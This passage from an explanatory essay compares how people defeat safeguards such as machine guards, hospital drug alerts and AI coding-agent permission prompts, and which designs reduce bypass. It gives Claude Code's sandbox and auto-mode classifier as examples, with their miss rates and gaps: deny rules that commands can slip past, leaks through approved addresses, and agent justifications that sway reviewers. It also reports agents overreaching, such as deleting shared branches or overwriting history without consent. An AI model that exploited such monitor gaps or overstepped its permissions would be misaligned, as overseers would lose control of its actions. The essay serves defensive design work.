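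This is a useful warning against judging a decision only by its result, but the theory can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Anyone can attribute an accident to too much efficiency or a missed deadline to too much thoroughness. To test the theory, researchers would have to predict when people will shorten a check. Evidence that people skip checks even when they gain nothing would count against it. The flight simulation comes close to showing this, because people who neglected the gauges did no better on their other tasks, although they may have saved mental effort that the scores didn't measure.

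The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to the joint's rubber seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and continued flying, so they came to expect damage that had once surprised them. Vaughan argued that pressure to launch had shaped what people regarded as normal, and that they largely followed their own procedures. She rejected the view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

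The machine operators who had come to see defeated guards as harmless fit this description. Vaughan's theory would be less likely to explain a particular case if people had known all along that the practice was unacceptable, or if the practice had been there from the start. Both are possible in factories. In the later German survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat a safeguard while installing or servicing a machine, and several reported machines that arrived with the spare part needed to defeat one. At those factories, at least, people did not come to accept the practice through a series of small steps.

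### When a check costs more than it saves

All three theories treat the skipped check as a loss of safety, but some checks aren't worth doing. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds, and one action in 10,000 would destroy 100 hours of work. A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, so an unchecked action costs 36 seconds on average. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches:

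| Dangerous actions caught | Average time saved per check | Gain or loss after the 10-second cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 seconds | 26 seconds gained |
| 28% | 10 seconds | About even |
| 13.6% | 4.9 seconds | 5.1 seconds lost |
| 5% | 1.8 seconds | 8.2 seconds lost |

The 13.6% is the testers' detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, and 5% is roughly their rate after 50 or more prompts. Over 10,000 actions, a reviewer would spend about 28 hours checking. A perfect reviewer would save 100 hours of work, but one who caught 13.6% would save only 13.6 hours, which is less than the time spent checking, and so would be better off not reviewing.

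That conclusion assumes each check takes 10 seconds. The testers may have spent much less on each prompt, and a two-second glance that caught 13.6% would be worthwhile. The conclusion also depends on how often actions are dangerous. If one in 1,000 were, even a reviewer who caught 13.6% would save 49 seconds per check on average. Averages are also a poor guide when one loss could ruin a company. Such a company might sensibly spend more than 36 seconds per action to avoid that loss.

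The example also shows how the three explanations fit together. A badly made safeguard takes longer to use or makes dangers harder to spot, and pressure makes each second more valuable. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions, which saves 18 seconds per 10-second check. If a deadline doubles the value of the reviewer's time, the check takes the equivalent of 20 seconds and is no longer worthwhile. If a better safeguard let the same reviewer catch 80%, each check would save 28.8 seconds and still be worth doing before the deadline.

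So far, the reviewer has borne the whole loss. Suppose instead that a developer bears a tenth of it, and an employer or its customers bear the rest. Even a perfect check then saves the developer only 3.6 seconds on average, so skipping it is reasonable for them, but everyone together loses 26 seconds each time. More time or a clearer screen might not change the developer's decision, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

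In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore computer security advice are often behaving rationally, because everyone has to make the effort to follow it while only a few would have suffered the attack. He calculated that if users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. Banks also refund many victims, which further reduces what users gain by being careful.

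The "externalities" in Herley's title are the burdens that security experts impose on users. Experts who recommend another check don't spend the time it takes, so they have little reason to stop adding checks. The problem is reversed for the developer in the example, whose carelessness harms other people. An organisation can have both problems if its security team ignores how much time prompts take and its developers approve them without considering what customers could lose.

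Herley's calculation is a good argument against asking everyone to spend time on a small average risk, but it doesn't justify ignoring a rare command that could delete a customer database. People also aren't always careful when they bear the loss themselves. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated machine safeguards. The operators risk their own hands, but most of those in the 2006 survey thought the danger was low, and 83% saw a benefit to the company in bypassing the guard.

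## Which design choices make bypass less likely?

The German machine operators could remove the guard and had a reason to. Designers can make a machine guard or an approval step harder to bypass, or give people less reason to bypass it, though each measure has a drawback. Randomised trials, all in hospitals, support only the first two measures below. The evidence for the others comes from company figures, single cases and experiments on attention.

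### Hard blocks for rare, irreversible actions

A hard block takes the decision away from the person in a hurry. The best test involved warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and TMP/Sulfa, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some kept prescribing them together.

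In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues began a randomised trial with 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals. Half continued to get phone calls. The other half got a pop-up that refused the order and called the drug combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe this as "nearly" a hard stop because clinicians could still call the pharmacist or enter the one accepted reason, that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

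The block changed what clinicians prescribed. After 57% of the 194 alerts, they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the phone-call group that would have triggered an alert. Clinicians could easily get past the block by giving pneumonia as the reason, but they did so for only seven alerts. The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, although the two groups still differed at the end.

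But the block also delayed or prevented treatment needed by 4 of the 52 patients whose orders set off the alert. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin one day and three days late. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial early. The board had hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it doubted whether the other group should go without it.

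The trial does not show whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers counted orders rather than bleeds. The ten-minute measure may also overstate the alert's effect, since a pharmacist could easily take longer than that to phone.

Whether a hard block is worthwhile depends mainly on how many of the blocked actions are legitimate. If half are legitimate, the block helps only when a bad action does more harm than delaying a good one. If only one in 1,000 is, the block can be worthwhile even when a delay does 900 times as much harm as a bad action. Strom said hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", according to the medical news site HCPLive, and gave the example of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. A limit on the total value of a share basket, which Citigroup lacked in London, is an equally good candidate for a hard block, because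 a trader hardly ever has a reason to sell $444bn of shares.

Claude Code has hard blocks of this kind. According to Anthropic's documentation, a "deny" rule stops an action in every mode, including the one that skips all prompts. But these rules match the text of a command, and when one optional feature is on, the agent can run commands in forms the rules don't match. A limit on an action's effect, such as money leaving an account, is more reliable because it applies however the command is written.

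### Fewer warnings, graded by severity

Most actions are not suitable for a hard block, so the next measure is to warn less often and make serious warnings look different from minor ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that checked orders with the same drug-interaction service. One hospital displayed alerts differently by severity and made the most severe ones hard stops, while the other did not grade its alerts.

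| | Graded alerts | Ungraded alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in one year | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that graded its alerts, partly because they could not override a hard stop. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, and doctors there accepted nearly three times as many of them. But the study compared only two hospitals and did not assign the systems at random, so differences between their staff or patients may explain some of the gap. Even so, it is worrying that doctors accepted only 34% of the most severe alerts at the hospital where all the alerts looked alike.

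Stronger evidence comes from a newer trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order during 2018 and 2019 to a system that warned only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the average number of high-risk combinations given fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 doses. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12%, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 18%. Only five of the units had interaction alerts beforehand, so the result mixes the effect of showing fewer, more relevant alerts with the effect of introducing alerts. The trial did not measure whether patients came to harm.

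Cutting warnings by severity alone achieved much less at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports what happened when the hospital switched off every interaction alert below "severe". The figures cover orders that set off a single alert, in the five months before and after the change:

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted | Alerts after | Accepted |
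|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but doctors may not have changed their behaviour. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, and a quarter of the alerts were severe, the overall rate before the change would still have been 2.1%. The hospital had also hoped that doctors would pay more attention to its other alerts, but they did not. This counts against the idea that people start reading alerts again as soon as there are fewer of them. Doctors who have learned over years to distrust pop-ups may need more than five months to change that habit. The remaining pop-ups also looked the same as before. They showed only the categories of the two drugs, and doctors had to click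 "Details" to see which drugs they were.

The change still saved time. Interaction alerts fell by 14,756 and accepted ones by 223, so the hospital lost roughly one accepted alert for every 66 it eliminated. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the 223 accepted alerts would have prevented.

Hospitals can often improve their alerts by finding the rules that cause the most false alarms. In one large teaching hospital, one combination of two types of blood thinner produced 49.8% of the very severe alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. The software produced false alarms because it checked for overlapping drugs across too long a period and ignored patient details such as heart-rhythm measurements. Fixing such rules takes expert time, which smaller hospitals may not have.

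Another option, though less certain to work, is to turn an interrupting warning into a note on the screen. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found positive results for such passive alerts, but only interrupting alerts had support from randomised trials.

### Limiting what the system can damage

A person needs to approve fewer actions if most actions can't do serious harm. Anthropic applied this idea in October 2025 by adding a sandbox to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the computer's operating system, not the AI model, enforces two limits. Commands can change files only in the project folder, and they can reach the internet only through a program that checks each address against an approved list. The same limits apply to scripts and other programs that a command starts. The developer gets a prompt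 only when the agent tries to reach something outside these limits.

In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which would cut a day's 300 prompts to 48. If attention fades as prompts accumulate, as it seemed to among Anthropic's 1,053 testers, developers should read the remaining 48 more carefully than they would have read all 300. Anthropic has not published a test of this, and the 84% figure does not measure harm. Sandboxing still has an advantage over better warnings, because its limits hold even if the developer approves everything inside them without reading it.

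Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A developer whose installation repeatedly fails in the sandbox has a good reason to switch it off.

Sandboxing also leaves gaps. The agent can still ruin the project folder, because it needs write access there. Anthropic warns that the sandbox for shell commands does not cover Claude Code's built-in file tools, and that an agent with any internet access can leak whatever it can read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that data can leak even through an approved address, and that strong isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring the agent.

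In the same article, Anthropic recommends that products aimed at office workers have a boundary that administrators set and users cannot lift. A programmer can usually judge whether a command should run outside the sandbox, but an office worker who has never used a command line can't, so the worker's approval would be only nominal.

Designers can also narrow an agent's permissions for each task, so that an agent asked to summarise a report can't send email. The risk is removing a permission the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two models that choose the permissions. A model the researchers had trained for the job removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. A general model given a few examples did so in 11%, but at most settings it left the agent with more dangerous permissions that it didn't need.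 If a fifth of tasks fail, users will soon look for the setting that grants every permission.

### Automated screening that refers risky actions to a person

Actions outside the sandbox still need a decision, but software can make the easy ones and refer the rest to a person. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Cursor asks only when the estimated risk passes a threshold, while Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent ask when its own confidence is low. Confidence is a poor guide when the agent is sure of something false, as Lobstar Wilde was about its token balance.

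Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model, the classifier. Suppose a developer says "clean up old branches", meaning copies of the code on their own computer, and the agent prepares to delete branches that the whole team shares. The action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. If none of them settles the matter, it lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without review.
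2. It sends nearly everything else, including this deletion, to the classifier, which starts with a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking.
3. If the fast check objects, the classifier examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If it still objects, the agent gets the refusal and usually looks for a safer way to continue. Here it should refuse, because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible.
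5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets ordinary permission prompts. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on.

Auto mode also suspends standing permissions that would let the agent run almost anything, such as a rule that allows every Python command. Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, stay in force. But Claude Code restores the broad rules when the user leaves auto mode, so someone who switches to manual approval to be more careful may get less protection than they expect.

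The second look in step 3 exists mainly to avoid false alarms. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent doing nothing wrong would reach twenty refusals after about 235 actions with the fast check alone, and after about 5,000 with both checks. Anthropic therefore accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer interruptions, as hospitals do when they switch off alerts.

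The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Later tests gave lower figures, but on different material. The classifier missed 11% of the commands planted in front of the 1,053 testers. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic reports that the resulting improvements cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, whereas the March examples came from real mistakes by an agent that was trying to help, so the figures don't show that auto mode now misses fewer such mistakes.

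In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests a remedy: stating in the request what the agent may and may not do. This helped automated checkers separate permitted actions from forbidden ones, although 26 misses and 14 wrongly blocked actions remained. It also requires users to think of the limits in advance.

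Under Anthropic's current rules, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite, so "you can force-push" is not enough. A user can also forbid an action in conversation, but the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the restriction can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

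### Does screening replace the person?

One objection to auto mode is that it solves the problem of people not checking by no longer asking them. If the prompt was meant to get a person's judgement, every action the classifier allows bypasses that safeguard with Anthropic's approval. The classifier can estimate what the user wants, but it can't consent for them, and most of its misses are errors about consent. It may also miss the same problems as the agent, since Anthropic makes both.

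One defence of auto mode is that the person's judgement was often missing already. Anthropic aims it mainly at people who would otherwise skip permissions, not as a substitute for carefully checking changes to critical systems. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended that users keep using isolated environments.

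That advice is sound but may be hard to follow, because a developer who has let the classifier handle a thousand commands must notice that the next one is different and switch modes. The operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty, since they had to take over at the hardest moment with the least practice. Teams can write "ask" rules for production commands, which still trigger prompts in auto mode, so that no one has to remember to switch.

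Referring an action to a person is also much weaker than blocking it. In the experiment with email, travel and shopping, a second group of 44 participants had a model that screened the assistant's 18 actions and referred 10 of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives the results for all three groups:

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Average time | Overreaching actions blocked |
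|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model, which referred doubtful actions | 10 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make participants more careful, at least over a session this short. The six-point gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

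The participants' own rules did worst because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without a prompt, but when an "ask" rule triggered a prompt about an overreaching action, people approved it two-thirds of the time. Standing rules may protect people better if designers suggest "never" for actions that few users want and explain what they would lose.

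### Approving a plan, and seeing what a step will do

Users of Claude Code reject plans 13 times as often as individual permission requests, so asking them to review a whole plan may be a better use of their attention. In plan mode, the agent reads the project and writes a proposal, but it generally can't edit the code until the user approves. The user can edit the plan directly or send it back with comments. Other products, such as the coding agent Devin, also let reviewers attach comments to their approval, which is more useful than only being able to click "yes" or "no".

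A high rejection rate doesn't measure how often reviewers catch bad plans, though, and nobody has shown that plan reviews prevent serious damage. Even when the plan is fine, the command may be wrong. A plan to delete temporary files would not have revealed the misplaced quotation marks that erased an entire drive. After approving a plan, the user chooses how Claude Code should handle the steps. One choice is auto mode. If the session started with the option to turn off permission checks, the user can also choose to get no further prompts, so a single approval permits everything that follows.

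The opposite problem arises when each step is harmless but the combination is forbidden. An agent might be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email those records to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

Simpler prompts could also show more useful facts. Zhong and colleagues point out that prompts show commands rather than what the commands would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone. Claude Code already collects some of this information for its classifier. When a command could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and gives the result to the classifier. The same result would help a person decide whether to approve the command.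 Adding these facts to prompts would take engineering work, and software can't always predict what an unfamiliar script will do.

### A second approver with separate information

A second approver helps most when they know something the first one doesn't. The teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of very severe alerts also had pharmacists review overrides. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, or about one accepted change for every 40 reviews. If each review took an assumed two minutes, each change would take 80 minutes of pharmacist time. That seems worthwhile to prevent a major bleed but excessive to correct a minor dosing error.

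This works partly because pharmacists have different training and aren't defending an order they just wrote. In the Revlon payment, all three approvers shared the same mistaken belief about the software. The separate information there could have been the amount about to leave the bank.

Anthropic applied this principle to its classifier, which does not see the agent's explanations or most of the results the agent gets back. An agent might write that an action "is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and a reviewer may believe it. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and results, the classifier did worse on the real overreaching actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A human approver could similarly read the original request and the proposed action before the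 agent's justification.

### Overrides that expire and leave a record

Citigroup raised a price limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and still had the higher limit two years later. If the change had expired after 30 days, someone would have had to renew it about 25 times before the incident, and could have noticed each time that markets had calmed down. The main advantage of an expiry date is that nobody has to remember to reverse the change. Its weakness is that after many renewals, people may approve them as automatically as they approve anything else.

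Coding agents offer shorter permissions too. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex both let users approve either a single action or a session or longer. In auto mode, permission to do something destructive normally covers one action, unless the user says it should continue to apply. A permission can also depend on results instead of a date. For example, European payment firms' exemptions can lapse when fraud rises.

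Logging overrides makes people answerable for them, but only if someone reads the log. Citigroup's managers, for example, weren't checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate. The log also has to distinguish forced approvals from ordinary ones, which Goldman's "autolocate" label did not. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions and lets the user approve a retry from the list.

Some systems make overrides more deliberate. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines one at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that requires a password to override an alert. Unlike an extra click, a password links the override to a person. A password is more doubtful as a deterrent, since Chrome's second click did not stop people from bypassing malware warnings, and someone who types a password twenty times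 a day will soon do it without thinking.

### Planted test items

A method used in airports could measure whether reviewers catch problems, which an approval log can't. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It then tells the screener whether they caught or missed the test image, and supervisors can compare scores over time.

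Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers did much the same with permission prompts, and it was safe because only the displayed text was dangerous. A company could do this during ordinary work to measure how often its own staff catch dangerous commands on their own projects. With one planted command in every 100 prompts, a developer would have to answer 2,000 prompts to produce 20 results. Even then, a developer who caught 17 of the 20 would score 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

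Planted items are less likely to fix the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. If one real command in 1,000 is dangerous and the company plants one in 100, dangerous-looking commands rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%, which is still rare. Planting enough to make them common would waste everyone's time. Feedback may help more, because a developer who learns immediately that they approved a planted deletion has evidence that they were overconfident. But if tests are frequent, people can learn to recognise them, or to assume that a real alarm is another test.

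### Asking in advance why people would defeat a guard

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, makes the designer consider the operator's motives. The designer lists the jobs that people do with the machine, from normal production to cleaning and fault-finding, and asks whether they can do each one with the guard working. The designer then asks what defeating the guard would gain them, such as speed, a better view or less effort. For the milling machine with the interlocked door, the answers might look like this:

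| Job | Possible with the door shut? | Gain from defeating the interlock | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a batch of parts | Yes | A few seconds per part | A door that opens and closes faster |
| Watching the first cut | Only with difficulty | A clear view | A larger window or a camera |
| Setting up a new job | No | The job becomes possible | A slow mode that runs with the door open while the operator holds down a button |

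Under the standard, designers should first remove the motive for bypassing a safeguard. If a motive remains, they should make bypass harder, for instance by using a switch that responds only to its own matching part or by mounting the switch out of reach. If they skip the first step and only make the switch harder to bypass, an operator setting up a job has no legitimate way to do it.

This approach fits the German surveys well, since many of the machines surveyed offered no safe way to do certain jobs with the guard working. But no controlled trial shows how much the standard reduces defeat. The approach also depends on the designer knowing how people actually use the machine, and the manufacturer pays for it at the design stage while the operator gets the benefit.

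The same questions apply outside factories. A hospital could ask what a nurse should do when a wristband won't scan, and provide a quick way to replace it before anyone starts copying barcodes. The maker of a coding agent could ask which routine tasks fail inside the sandbox, because developers will turn the sandbox off for those tasks.

### A remedy for each form of bypass

| Form of bypass | Most promising remedy | Main cost or weakness |
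|---|---|---|
| Disabling the check | A sandbox or automated screening, so that fewer people want to disable it, and an administrator's lock for those who still do | Upkeep, failed tasks and the classifier's misses |
| Approving in batches | Sending fewer items for review, or asking about one plan | A sound plan can contain a bad step |
| Standing permission | Narrow permissions that expire, and "never" rules for actions few people want | Renewals can become automatic |
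| Using a path that lacks the check | A hard limit that every route must pass | It delays legitimate actions too |
| Loosening the threshold | A second person's approval and an automatic return to the old value | Someone must judge the reason and read the log |
| Nominal approval | Fewer, graded warnings that display the effect of the action, with planted tests to measure attention | People may take a long time to trust warnings again |
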